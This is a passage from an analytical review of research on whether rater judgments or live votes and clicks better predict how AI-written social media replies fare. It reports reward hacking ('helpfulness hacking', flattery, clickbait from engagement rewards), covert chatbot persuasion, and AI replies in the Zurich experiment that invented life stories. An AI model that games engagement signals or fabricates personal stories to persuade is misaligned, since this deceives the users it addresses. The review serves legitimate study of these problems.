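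The study makes a large, general penalty for machine-sounding prose unlikely, at least for long comments. It is weaker evidence about what happens when readers know a machine wrote a comment, because nobody recorded which comments readers suspected. The detector also misses well-disguised machine text. Lowering its threshold from 99% to 95% doubled the estimated amount of machine text, so the human group probably included some machine-written comments, which would hide part of any real difference.

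### Can readers tell?

In *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech*, Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues (2024) asked two research assistants to sort replies to hate speech into human-written and machine-written. The human replies came from Reddit users and paid crowdworkers. The machine replies came from Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, which the researchers had prompted or trained in four ways.

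The assistants easily recognised the output of three of the four methods, with F1 scores between 0.94 and 0.96. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Their score was only 0.55 for replies from a version fine-tuned on existing counterspeech, and they were right about 55% of the time. Yet they agreed with each other on 94% of their answers in that test, so they evidently shared an idea of how a machine writes that didn't fit these replies. A trained classifier scored 0.86 on the fine-tuned replies, so there were differences that the assistants didn't notice.

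Machine replies were more polite on average, and most were less specific than those from ordinary Reddit users. One method kept producing lines such as "I encourage you to strive for inclusivity, empathy, and respect for all people." But some of the paid human writers sounded just as mechanical, and the assistants had trouble with stock phrases like "Use of such language or words is not acceptable", which a person had written.

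Sounding machine-written is different from being machine-written, and a formulaic style isn't always a disadvantage. In the counterspeech field experiment on X, a stock warning did better than replies a model wrote for each post. Crowdworkers also preferred counterspeech they found more machine-like. Song and colleagues argue that human-like replies should be more effective, but they didn't post any, so their study shows only which replies people can recognise.

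Ordinary users probably recognise fewer machine-written replies than the assistants did. The assistants knew that some of the replies were machine-written and were looking for them, while people reading a thread usually aren't looking. Replies from newer models may also be harder to spot than those from Llama 2. But regular users of a community may notice that an account posts long, polite answers at all hours, a pattern that raters can't see in isolated replies.

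### What Koko's users knew

A company's account from 2023 appears to show that knowing a machine helped write a message changes how people receive it. Koko, an online service where people who are struggling ask other users for support, ran a short trial in which helpers could have GPT-3 draft a message, then edit, send or reject it. Rob Morris, a co-founder, described the result in a Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4000 people*. Across about 30,000 messages, recipients rated the AI-assisted ones significantly higher than those that people wrote alone. But Morris said that when people found out about the machine's part in the messages, "it didn't work."

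In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris said the "people" were himself and the Koko team, although most readers had thought he meant recipients who loved the messages until they found out. He said users had learned about the feature when they signed up, and each AI-assisted message carried a notice that the sender had written it "in collaboration with Koko Bot". If so, recipients gave the higher ratings to messages labeled as AI-assisted, which is evidence against a penalty for machine authorship.

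Neither the original thread nor the later explanation is reliable. IFLScience's *Controversial experiment saw mental health support provided using AI* notes that people doubted whether the two were consistent. According to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), Morris had no official data to share, and the notice didn't explain how much of the message the bot had written, so a recipient could have thought the bot only corrected the spelling.

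The comparison would be hard to interpret even with the data. Helpers decided when to use the bot, so they may have used it for easier requests. Response times also fell by half, to under a minute, and somebody in distress may rate a quick answer highly regardless of who wrote it. Morris himself, as quoted by Gizmodo, objected partly to the style of the messages, which were well written but formulaic enough that one could recognise the bot after a while. Recipients who saw only a few messages may never have noticed the pattern.

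### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

To isolate the effect of believing that a machine wrote a text, researchers have to keep the text the same and change only who readers think wrote it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that did this. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner who tried to change their mind. Some believed the partner was an AI chatbot and others believed it was another participant, but a language model wrote the replies in both cases.

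People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in trying to persuade an AI, so they defended their own view less and became more open to the opposing one.

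This is the clearest causal evidence on how knowing that a machine wrote a message affects its reception, and it suggests a benefit rather than a penalty. The result might not hold on social media, because the participants were in a private conversation about a harmless subject, with no audience and no way to vote. Someone corrected by a bot in public may want to defend themselves to other readers, even if they think the bot can't be persuaded.

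The participants had also agreed to have the conversation, which can matter a lot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people in which a single openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moved opinion on an economic policy by the equivalent of 21 percentage points. When a chatbot instead argued covertly against people's views whenever the subject came up naturally, eight weeks of use moved opinion by 1 point. The experiment didn't test the effect of authorship, since everyone was using a chatbot, and the two treatments also differed in how directly the chatbot argued. But it suggests that experiments in which people must engage with an argument can overstate its effect in ordinary use.

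On a social media site, a label could therefore put people off reading a reply, but make those who do read it less inclined to argue. Ratings of labelled replies would not capture the first effect, because raters have to read everything they judge. A live trial could measure both effects by randomly labelling some replies without changing their text. Podolak and colleagues ran an openly labelled bot on X, but had no unlabelled version to compare it with.

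## Can a system learn from clicks and votes instead of raters?

If raters are poor at predicting what users will do, developers can train a system on users' reactions. The clearest account of an attempt comes from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Its language model at first did worse with live users than a simple rule, but did slightly better once Nextdoor used a reward model trained on clicks to choose which text to send. However, higher scores from the reward model didn't reliably bring more engagement.

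Nextdoor's system wrote subject lines for emails about neighbours' posts, a task close to conversation but not the same as replying. In *Let AI Entertain You*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran no rating study. They judged for themselves that a generated line could be more informative and still get fewer clicks, so the case is evidence about what developers expect of users rather than about raters.

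### Why the post's own words did better

A low click rate doesn't always mean that readers disliked the text. Nextdoor used to take the first few words of a post as the subject line. For one post, that was "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", and ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" ChatGPT's line drew 56% as many clicks per email as the original. Zeng and colleagues thought it looked like a marketing phrase. The line also revealed the petition's topic, so some people may have learned all they wanted without clicking.

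The broader tests counted sessions, or visits to Nextdoor, and compared each method with using the post's first words:

| Method | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes the line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT copies a phrase from the post | −2.8% |
| A reward model chooses between the first words and ChatGPT's phrase | +1% |

Telling ChatGPT to copy instead of write recovered more than half the loss. The third method also raised weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. Zeng and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

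Nextdoor had similar trouble with notifications and email invitations. A follow-up paper, *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), reports tests of three kinds of ChatGPT text in phone notifications. People opened these 86% to 94% as often as notifications that used the neighbour's own words, and again the version that copied from the post came closest. ChatGPT's text also didn't increase the number of people who accepted email invitations to join Nextdoor, even after human editors revised it.

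### How the reward model learned from clicks

In A/B tests, Zeng and colleagues sent the same post to different users under two subject lines, one written by ChatGPT and one taken from the post's first words, so the topic couldn't explain a difference in clicks. They counted ChatGPT's line as the winner if its click rate was more than 1.10 times that of the first words, and the first words as the winner if the ratio was below 0.90. They discarded posts with ratios in between and posts that Nextdoor had sent fewer than 300 times. This left about 50,000 training examples, of which ChatGPT had won 40%.

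They used these examples to fine-tune a small version of GPT-3. The best result came from a pointwise reward model, which reads a post with one subject line and answers yes or no to whether the line is excellent. Its score for line $y$ on post $x$ is

$$r(x,y)=\log P(\text{yes}\mid x,y)$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for one line and 0.4 for another, the system sends the first. A pairwise model, which takes both lines as input and picks the better one, was slightly less accurate.

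In best-of-N selection, a system generates N candidates and sends the one with the highest score. Nextdoor's successful version chose between two candidates, the post's first words and ChatGPT's phrase.

Before training on clicks, GPT-3.5 picked the winning line 42.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If the test posts had the same mix of winners as the training data, always choosing ChatGPT's line would have scored 40%. The untrained model may therefore have tended to choose generated lines, though Zeng and colleagues don't report which lines it chose.

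The trained reward model was right 66.85% of the time, about as often as the one that Kumar and colleagues trained on Reddit votes. Always choosing the post's first words would have scored about 60%. When the model chose ChatGPT's line, users had preferred that line 67% of the time, but it found only 37% of the cases that ChatGPT had won. Assuming the same mix of winners, those figures imply that it chose ChatGPT's line for about 22% of posts and the post's first words for the rest. Much of the fix was therefore to return to the neighbour's own words and use ChatGPT mainly when a post began with something like "Good morning neighbors."

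Some of the remaining errors were probably unavoidable because the labels were noisy. Nextdoor sent each post about 600 times on average. If half of those emails carried each line and 5% of recipients clicked, each line would get about 15 clicks, and a difference of two would usually be enough to name a winner. Even if users liked both lines equally, chance would produce a winner for about three-quarters of posts. In one published example, ChatGPT's line won even though both lines read "Mike's Carwash scratched my car".

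### Higher scores without more engagement

Zeng and colleagues found no clear gain with live users from choosing the best of more than two generated lines, even though larger pools produced higher scores. When ChatGPT wrote several lines for each post, the best of two scored 18% higher than a single line, the best of three 29%, the best of four 36% and the best of five 42%.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that random noise hid the benefit. Nextdoor normally stores ChatGPT's lines for each post and shares them between the groups in a test, so that every group draws on the same candidates. Without that sharing in this test, one group could by chance get a better line for a popular post than another group, which would make a small gain hard to detect. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report repeating the test with shared lines.

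The scores would have risen even if they were unrelated to what users wanted, because the highest of five random numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of three 0.85, the highest of four 1.03 and the highest of five 1.16. The reported gains are almost exactly proportional to these numbers, so they show that ChatGPT's lines varied in score but not that the higher-scoring lines were better.

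How much users gain depends on how much of that variation reflects their preferences. Suppose a line's score $s$ is the sum of its real appeal $q$ and an unrelated error $e$, both following bell curves. The expected appeal of a line with a given score is then

$$E[q\mid s]=\bar q+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(s-\bar s)$$

where the bars mark averages and the $\sigma^2$ terms are variances. If real appeal accounts for a quarter of the variance in scores, users get a quarter of the apparent improvement. The rest comes from picking lines that the reward model has overrated.

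The reward model may also have been poorly suited to the larger pools. It had learned from comparisons between a neighbour's words and ChatGPT's, so it had little training in choosing among five lines by ChatGPT. From Zeng and colleagues' description of the test, the larger pools seem to have contained only ChatGPT's lines. If so, they left out the post's first words, which users liked more often than not.

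Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model to write subject lines, using the winning ones as training data. The reward model scored the small model's lines at least as high as the post's first words in 84% of cases, compared with 45% for ChatGPT. This result was misleading because most of those lines were identical to the first words, which the model was meant to improve on, and Nextdoor kept ChatGPT.

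A reward model scores replies offline even when it learns from live users, so its scores also need a live test. Sometimes the live results agree with the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a chatbot's message will get a "Love" reaction. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each of three versions, the versions trained more heavily on this score got more Love reactions, as the offline scores had suggested. A test of that size can also detect gains that a smaller one would miss.

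### An agent that learned which questions people answer

Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, came closer to the case of social media replies. Their agent commented on strangers' Instagram photos with questions such as "What material is the table made of?", and used the answers to improve a computer vision model. It learned from a weighted sum of two rewards:

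$$R=\alpha R_{\text{interaction}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{knowledge}}$$

The interaction reward came from a model that predicted whether people would answer a question, based on their responses to earlier ones. The knowledge reward favoured questions about things for which the vision model's predictions were uncertain.

Over eight months and 236,000 comments, the share of the agent's questions that got an informative answer rose from 22% to 33%. When people edited the questions to make them more appealing, the rate was 37%, so the agent came fairly close to human skill at this narrow task. Two comparison agents got fewer answers over time, so the rise wasn't simply due to users becoming friendlier. One of them used only the knowledge reward and asked questions that were too long or too hard, and its rate fell to 12.3%.

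Another version used only the interaction reward. It got the most answers, so anyone judging the agents by response rate alone would have chosen it. But it got those answers by asking the same few easy questions, such as what colour a shirt was, and its vision model stopped improving.

Krishna and colleagues didn't ask raters which agent's questions were better, so the experiment can't show a rank reversal between raters and live users. They did pay crowdworkers to check each question for offensive content before posting it. Raters may be better suited to this screening than to predicting popularity.

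The Zurich experiment's weaker results for community-aligned replies suggest that learning from success doesn't always work. The model behind those replies imitated successful comments, whereas Nextdoor's reward model and the Instagram agent also learned from failures.

### Does engagement reward provocation and flattery?

People reply to insults and click on bad news, so a system rewarded for replies or clicks may learn to write both. A system rewarded for approval may learn to flatter.

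In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) compared several such rewards. Using 3.1 million messages that the chatbot BlenderBot had sent to the public, they trained models to predict how users would respond. One model predicted whether the user would reply, another whether the reply would be long, and others whether it would be positive or joyful. For each new message, they generated 20 candidates, kept the one the model scored highest, and had crowdworkers compare it with the original chatbot's reply.

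| Response that the system aimed for | Comparisons won minus lost | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 points | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

A language model labelled the controversial and unfriendly replies, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 replies per row. At that sample size, the drop in controversial replies from 17% to 8.5% is probably real, the rise to 24.5% is borderline, and the differences in unfriendliness could be due to chance.

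Raters might not have caught the problem. Crowdworkers liked the version that aimed for long answers best, though it was no less controversial than the original and may have been less friendly. Pang and colleagues never released the new versions, so nobody knows whether aiming for joyful answers would have made users happier.

Nextdoor's examples show how selecting for clicks can favour dramatic text. In one, the reward model correctly replaced "Good morning neighbors." with a line about a boyfriend who had left and taken the only car. In another, a line about a condo fire replaced "Friends of ours!" The prompt also told ChatGPT to arouse curiosity by leaving off the last part of a sentence. Zeng and colleagues say that copying the user's words prevents invented claims and marketing language, and that the reward model helps to keep out clickbait. The first claim is convincing, but the second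 is less so, because training on clicks does not teach a model to reject a true but sensational phrase.

There is less evidence about flattery. The chatbot version trained hardest to earn Love reactions got more of them, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily. This failure resembles flattery in that users show more approval while the service gets worse. No one appears to have tested whether a system that learns from upvotes flatters the community it posts in.

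One defence is to measure whether users come back, not just whether they click. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used a reward model trained on user interactions to filter a chatbot's replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Users who felt only irritated would presumably have left. But people also return to things they wish they used less, so measuring retention only partly solves the problem.

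Choosing a different signal is another defence, and Pang and colleagues' results suggest that it can help. But they warn that a chatbot trained to avoid controversy may avoid serious subjects, such as a user's anger about injustice. Combining rewards, as Krishna and colleagues did, makes it harder for a system to succeed by exploiting just one, although someone still has to choose the second reward.

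### When the platform's users are the raters

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, relies on ratings from the platform's users instead of annotators. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and since September 2025 AI systems have been able to write them too. Other volunteers rate the notes they encounter on the live platform, and these ratings determine whether everyone else sees a note. The raters are self-selected, so their opinions may differ from those of ordinary readers or of the person whose post the note corrects.

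X doesn't simply count the ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain that its algorithm models user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u\cdot f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous user $u$ is. The product $f_u\cdot f_n$ measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal across viewpoints, and X shows the note only if $i_n$ is high enough. If one political camp loves a note and the other hates it, the viewpoint term explains most of the ratings and $i_n$ stays low. This largely removes the reward for rallying one side against the other, though a note that repeats an error both sides believe could still score well.

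Even here, the better-rated text doesn't always do better. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. But 13.1% of the AI notes qualified for public display, compared with 18.0% of the human notes.

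Timing probably explains much of this. X offers a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, so the AI notes usually came later and got fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes). The algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher (0.21 versus 0.18), but the difference in how many would have qualified for display was no longer significant.

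Raters who found fault with a note were more likely to call it unnecessary if an AI had written it (36.6% against 25.7%). The AI often tried to correct jokes and opinions. A typical offline study would miss this because its raters compare corrections for posts that researchers have already decided need one.

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0% of all AI notes reached public display from September 2025 to March 2026, about twice the human rate of 8.9%. This seems to contradict Li and Bakker, but the choice of posts may account for most of the gap. People can write notes on any post, while AI writers work from posts that users have flagged. On the posts that Li and Bakker's system chose, 18.0% of human notes also reached public display.

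X's own Community Writer selects among drafts much as Nextdoor did, but on a larger scale. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how two language models, one of them trained on what raters had found helpful, each draft up to three notes. A model trained on past ratings and outcomes picks the best draft from each, and other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. The system deletes a posted note if its first ratings look bad.

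In June 2026, this system wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown publicly, while using only 22% of the raters' work. These results show that feedback from live users can support a successful system, but not how much the learning contributes, because Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, don't report a comparison with the same system without its trained models. The system also does well partly because it chooses promising posts and writes quickly.

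Asking raters for advice as well as scores has been less successful. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines notes that an AI drafts and then revises in response to raters' suggestions. The notes generally became more helpful, but they were shown publicly less often than notes written by people or AI alone, and a lack of ratings was a major obstacle. This shortage affects all of Community Notes, and *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never show one.

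Li and colleagues warn that a system learning from these ratings could become good at writing notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are false, which they call "helpfulness hacking", or could settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest rewarding novelty as well as predicted ratings, so that the system keeps trying new approaches. Blandness may matter more as fewer writers produce the notes. According to the news site Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. If those systems learn from the same ratings and converge on one style, raters will have fewer alternatives to choose from.

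## When ratings and votes disagree, which should be believed?

Votes depend partly on factors such as who saw a reply first and how high on the page it appeared, so a system that learns from votes also learns from those factors. That is a reason to distrust votes when they contradict raters, but not to dismiss them. A randomised live trial with enough replies, often more than a thousand per system, is better evidence of what a community will like than any rating. Votes are much less useful for judging whether a reply is true or harmful, and the right raters are a better guide to that.

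### How much does one early vote matter?

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested whether people vote differently after seeing somebody else's vote. In a five-month experiment covering 101,281 comments on a news-sharing site, they randomly altered the scores of some new comments. According to MIT News, a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely than an untouched one to get a favourable vote from its next reader, and its final score averaged 25% higher. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect because other readers corrected them with upvotes. The final score depends partly on which votes happened to come first, which Taylor (2013) calls path dependence in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*.

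The effect of early votes appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". Jokes and GIFs are probably closest to "fun", so early votes may influence them less.

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) describe a similar test on Reddit, where a higher score also moves a post up the page. A program gave each new post one upvote, one downvote or nothing, at random, and recorded the score four days later. Across 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and a downvote lowered it by 5%, not counting the program's own vote. An upvote also made a post about 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points. Glenski and Weninger attribute the increase mainly to visibility. Visibility can't explain the 2013 result because, as they note, the earlier site listed comments by date, not by score.

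They also ran the test on 96,486 Reddit comments. A downvote cut the final score by 37%, while an upvote had no significant effect on the average. These figures are less reliable because the group sizes were too unequal. Each treatment was supposed to be equally likely, so the groups should have differed by a few hundred comments at most, but 35,704 comments received an upvote and only 28,952 received nothing. Either the assignment was uneven or comments dropped out unevenly later, and both could bias the comparison.

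People may also follow the crowd less when they can judge quality for themselves. *Culling the herd* (2016), which reports randomised experiments with video on demand, tentatively suggests that ratings are less prone to herding when consumers have enough outside information about a product. People can read all of a short reply before voting on it, which may make their votes less prone to herding too.

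### Timing, position and reputation

*Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) compared articles on the technology site Hacker News that entered its main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. Whether such an article started on the front page depended largely on what else people had posted. Articles that started there finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those on the second page. Stoddard also cites research showing that more than half of Reddit's popular images had failed to attract attention when they were posted earlier. *Top Comment or Flop Comment?* (2020) found that upvotes and replies in the Guardian's comment section both correlate with the order in which comments were posted.

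In *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to score comments on seven qualities, including relevance and empathy. The 3.16 million comments came from mental-health subreddits, where people seek help. Comments posted in the first half-hour scored lower than those posted in the next half-hour, but earlier comments tended to get more upvotes. Comments with more votes had only very slightly higher GPT-4 scores (a correlation of 0.08). The top comment under each post averaged 5.63 out of 10, while the comment GPT-4 scored highest averaged 7.83.

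That last gap overstates the voters' mistakes because GPT-4 both picked the winners and graded them. Nextdoor's best-of-five scores overstated its gains in much the same way. LLM judges have also been poor at predicting votes elsewhere, so some of the disagreement may reflect GPT-4's preferences. The advantage of posting early doesn't depend on GPT-4, though. It was larger than in a simulation where votes arrived at a steady rate and were assigned at random to the comments already posted.

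Timing, position and early votes are hard to separate because each affects the others. A good answer also attracts both early and late votes, so a simple regression attributes the effect of the answer's own appeal to its early votes. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) addressed this with instrumental variables, which are factors that change an answer's early votes or position but have no other route to its final score. On the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, the estimated effect of early votes was about half as large as in ordinary regression. The effect of position was up to 1.9 times as large as in ordinary regression, and the effect of the answerer's gold badges was 1.6 to 2.2 times as large. These estimates depend on the instruments being valid, which researchers can argue for but not fully test.

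Another approach is to correct the votes themselves. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, model the chance that a vote on an answer is positive as

$$P(\text{upvote})=\sigma\left(q+\lambda R+\nu L+\frac{\beta}{1+D}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, $q$ is the answer's quality, $R$ is the share of earlier votes that were positive, $L$ is the answer's relative length and $D$ is its position, with 1 at the top. The model learns the weights $\lambda$, $\nu$ and $\beta$ from the order in which votes arrived. It then estimates how people would have voted if every answer had held the same position with the same earlier votes. The corrected rankings agreed better with GPT-4o's assessment than Stack Exchange's own rankings did. However, the data don't show who read an answer without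 voting, and the method assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both an answer's position and its votes. A randomised trial needs no such assumption.

### What kind of writing gets votes?

In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, a search tool that combines Reddit comments into a single machine-written answer. They asked it each of 10,000 questions three times and collected the 337,690 threads it drew on, which contained 14.68 million comments. This let them compare how comments in the same thread were written with the scores those comments received.

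Formal comments tended to score higher, while comments that described personal experience or expressed positive feelings scored lower. Toxic and negative comments scored only very slightly higher. An increase of one standard deviation in toxicity apparently went with a rise of about one percentile point within the thread.

The advantage for formal prose fits La Cava and colleagues' finding that comments flagged as machine-written rarely scored worse than others. Their results fit the penalty for positive feeling less well, because the flagged comments in support communities were warmer and often did better. That penalty may partly reflect position, since people often post thanks and sympathy deep in a thread, where few others see them, and the analysis of votes doesn't appear to adjust for depth. The figures therefore don't show that a developer could raise a reply's score by making it colder.

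The search tool extends the influence of early votes beyond the original thread. The comments it used had a median score at the 91st percentile of their thread, compared with the 45th for the rest. They also appeared earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours. A comment that happened to get upvotes in its first hour may therefore reach people who never open the thread.

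### The case for votes

Despite these distortions, votes reflect what people like. In *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018), players of an online game saw two images from the same subreddit, without their scores, and chose the one they preferred. About 50 people judged each of 400 pairs. The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, and in nearly 90% when one image came from the top 5% of its subreddit and the other from the bottom half. Few pairs were that uneven, so the second figure is imprecise, but a large gap in votes is evidently a much better guide to what people prefer than a small one.

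Berry and Taylor (2017), in *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square*, found that votes and ratings broadly agree on Facebook too. In an experiment with 25.9 million people, they randomly showed the comments under public posts either newest first or ranked by other users' feedback. They measured quality with a model trained on professional raters' judgments of whether a comment added to the discussion. Ranking by feedback raised the predicted quality of the comments people saw from 0.20 to 0.45. Some of this gain was easy to achieve because many of the newest comments only tagged a friend.

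Stoddard also defends votes. For articles on Hacker News and five subreddits, he found correlations of 0.54 to 0.80 between an article's score and its estimated quality. He defined quality as the score an article would have received if all articles had been seen equally often, and estimated it from the votes. The result suggests that position didn't badly distort how scores reflected users' preferences, but it doesn't show that outside raters would share those preferences. It also covers only articles that received some attention, and about 3,500 of the 5,000 submitted to Hacker News never reached the main ranking.

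### What randomising fixes

Random assignment gives each system about the same share of busy threads, good positions and generous first voters. But it can't remove advantages that come from the system itself. If one model takes ten minutes longer to write each reply, its replies will always appear later and probably get fewer votes. A developer choosing a product should count that against the model, but a researcher comparing the text should post every reply after the same delay. Giving each system its own account causes a similar problem, because an account that does well early may gain a reputation that brings it more votes.

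Luck with early votes also still affects the scores. Stoddard describes the MusicLab experiment, in which visitors to a music site entered one of eight separate copies of it, each ranking the same unknown songs by downloads within that copy. The best songs did better on average, but a song could lead in one copy and go almost unnoticed in another. Random assignment keeps this luck from favoring any group on average, but the luck still makes scores vary more, so the trial needs more replies.

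Early votes can also exaggerate a real difference. Suppose system A's replies get an early upvote 60% of the time and system B's 50%, and that this vote adds 25% to the final score, as in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment. A's average then rises by 15% and B's by 12.5%, so A gains only about 2% relative to B. The influence of one early vote is therefore a poor explanation for a large gap in a big randomised trial, though ranking effects could build up over many votes.

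Randomising also can't change who votes. Glenski and Weninger found that most of the comments they sampled never received a vote, and they cite a rule of thumb that about 90% of users only read. Those who do vote can outvote a minority with a serious objection. The upvote score doesn't show how divided voters are, so a divisive reply can beat one that fewer people upvoted but nobody disliked. The community might reasonably prefer the reply nobody disliked.

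### What raters catch that votes miss

Raters can check facts that voters have little reason to check. Dev and colleagues cite research showing that most Reddit users don't read the articles they vote on, so a reply that misdescribes an article could still score well. In the Zurich experiment, many of the replies that persuaded people included invented life stories. A rater who knew a machine had written the replies would have recognised the stories as false.

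Votes are also a crude way to report harm. Zellers and colleagues let raters mark advice as dangerous, but on Reddit a downvote for dangerous advice counts the same as one for a dull joke. Some harmful replies may also be popular. Wang and Jurgens warn that their GIF models probably repeat stereotypes, such as associating African Americans with strong emotions, because the models learn from the GIFs people already use. Such a GIF could earn many upvotes from people it doesn't affect.

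The people most affected by a reply may have little influence on its score. Someone who asks for advice has one vote at most, and the target of a hateful post may never open the thread. Researchers can find these people and ask them about the reply, but hiring crowdworkers who are also bystanders would not be enough.

Ratings offer these advantages only if researchers choose suitable raters and ask the right questions. A hurried crowdworker asked whether a reply is appropriate won't check the dose of a medicine. But if qualified raters find a reply false or dangerous, its popularity is no reason to post it. If they only find it less funny or less apt than another, a large trial in the community should carry more weight than their ratings.

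### How many replies does a live trial need?

Many trials are too small to overrule raters. When a few replies collect most of the votes, the number of replies needed from each system is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{2\times 7.85\times\left(\frac{1}{\mu}+\frac{1}{\theta}\right)}{(\log r)^2}$$

Here $r$ is the ratio of the two systems' expected scores, so a 15% drop means $r=0.85$. The average score is $\mu$, and $\theta$ describes how evenly votes are spread across replies. It is low when a few replies get most of the votes, and it is the reciprocal of the $\kappa$ in the GIF trial's regression. The sum in brackets is the variance of a reply's score divided by $\mu^2$. The factor of 2 is there because both systems' averages are uncertain. The 7.85 is $(1.96+0.84)^2$, where 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

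In the GIF trial, $\theta$ was 0.548. Wang and Jurgens say that most replies stayed near Imgur's default score of 1, so an average of 1.3 is a reasonable assumption. Detecting a 15% drop then takes about 1,540 replies per system:

$$n\approx\frac{2\times7.85\times(0.769+1.825)}{(-0.1625)^2}\approx1{,}540$$

Detecting a 15% rise takes about 2,085 replies per system, because this is a smaller change on the logarithmic scale than the drop. The assumed average score has a limited effect, because $1/\theta$ is the larger term. Even with an average score of 10, the trial would need about 1,140 replies per system to detect the drop, so posting in busier threads is a poor substitute for posting more often.

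The GIF trial's 8,369 replies would have come to 1,674 per system if divided equally, so it was about the right size to detect a difference of 15%. Smaller trials do much worse:

| Replies per system | Smallest drop it would detect 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a 15% drop |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 36% | 17% |
| 500 | 25% | 36% |
| 1,540 | 15% | 80% |
| 15,500 | 5% | over 99% |

Small trials also exaggerate the differences they find. With 200 replies per system, a measured drop must be at least 27% to be statistically significant, so a true drop of 15% would either go undetected or appear nearly twice as large as it is.

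In a trial of five systems, testing all ten pairs with a Bonferroni correction raises the number from 1,540 to about 2,600 each. Even that may be too low, because the formula assumes that replies are independent, which isn't quite true when the same users vote on many of them.

### A design for a fairer test

No published study of social media replies appears to combine all the steps below. Suppose a team wants to compare five systems that reply to posts in one Reddit community.

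1. Get the moderators' consent and have them tell members when the trial will run and that machines will write some of the replies. This should avoid the kind of dispute that followed the Zurich experiment. Nobody seems to have measured how such a notice affects voting. It would apply to all five systems, so the comparison between them may hold even if every score falls.

2. Draw the messages from that community, including short ones and ones with pictures, and show raters the whole thread. In the GIF study, the raters judged replies to tweets but the votes came from Imgur. Removing this mismatch is sensible, though no study has shown how much difference it makes.

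3. Rate the exact replies that go live. Somebody should screen each one for harm before it is posted, but full ratings would delay the replies and could cost them votes. The team can save copies and later have raters judge a random sample without seeing the scores. This avoids the problem in Cima and colleagues' study, where raters saw only typical replies and none of the toxic ones.

4. Recruit raters from the community, along with some outsiders for comparison. The evidence for this step is weak. In GuessTheKarma, players who were active in a subreddit guessed its higher-scoring image 62.8% of the time, and people who didn't use Reddit did so 63.5% of the time. Almost anyone can judge those images, so membership may matter more when replies depend on running jokes or technical knowledge.

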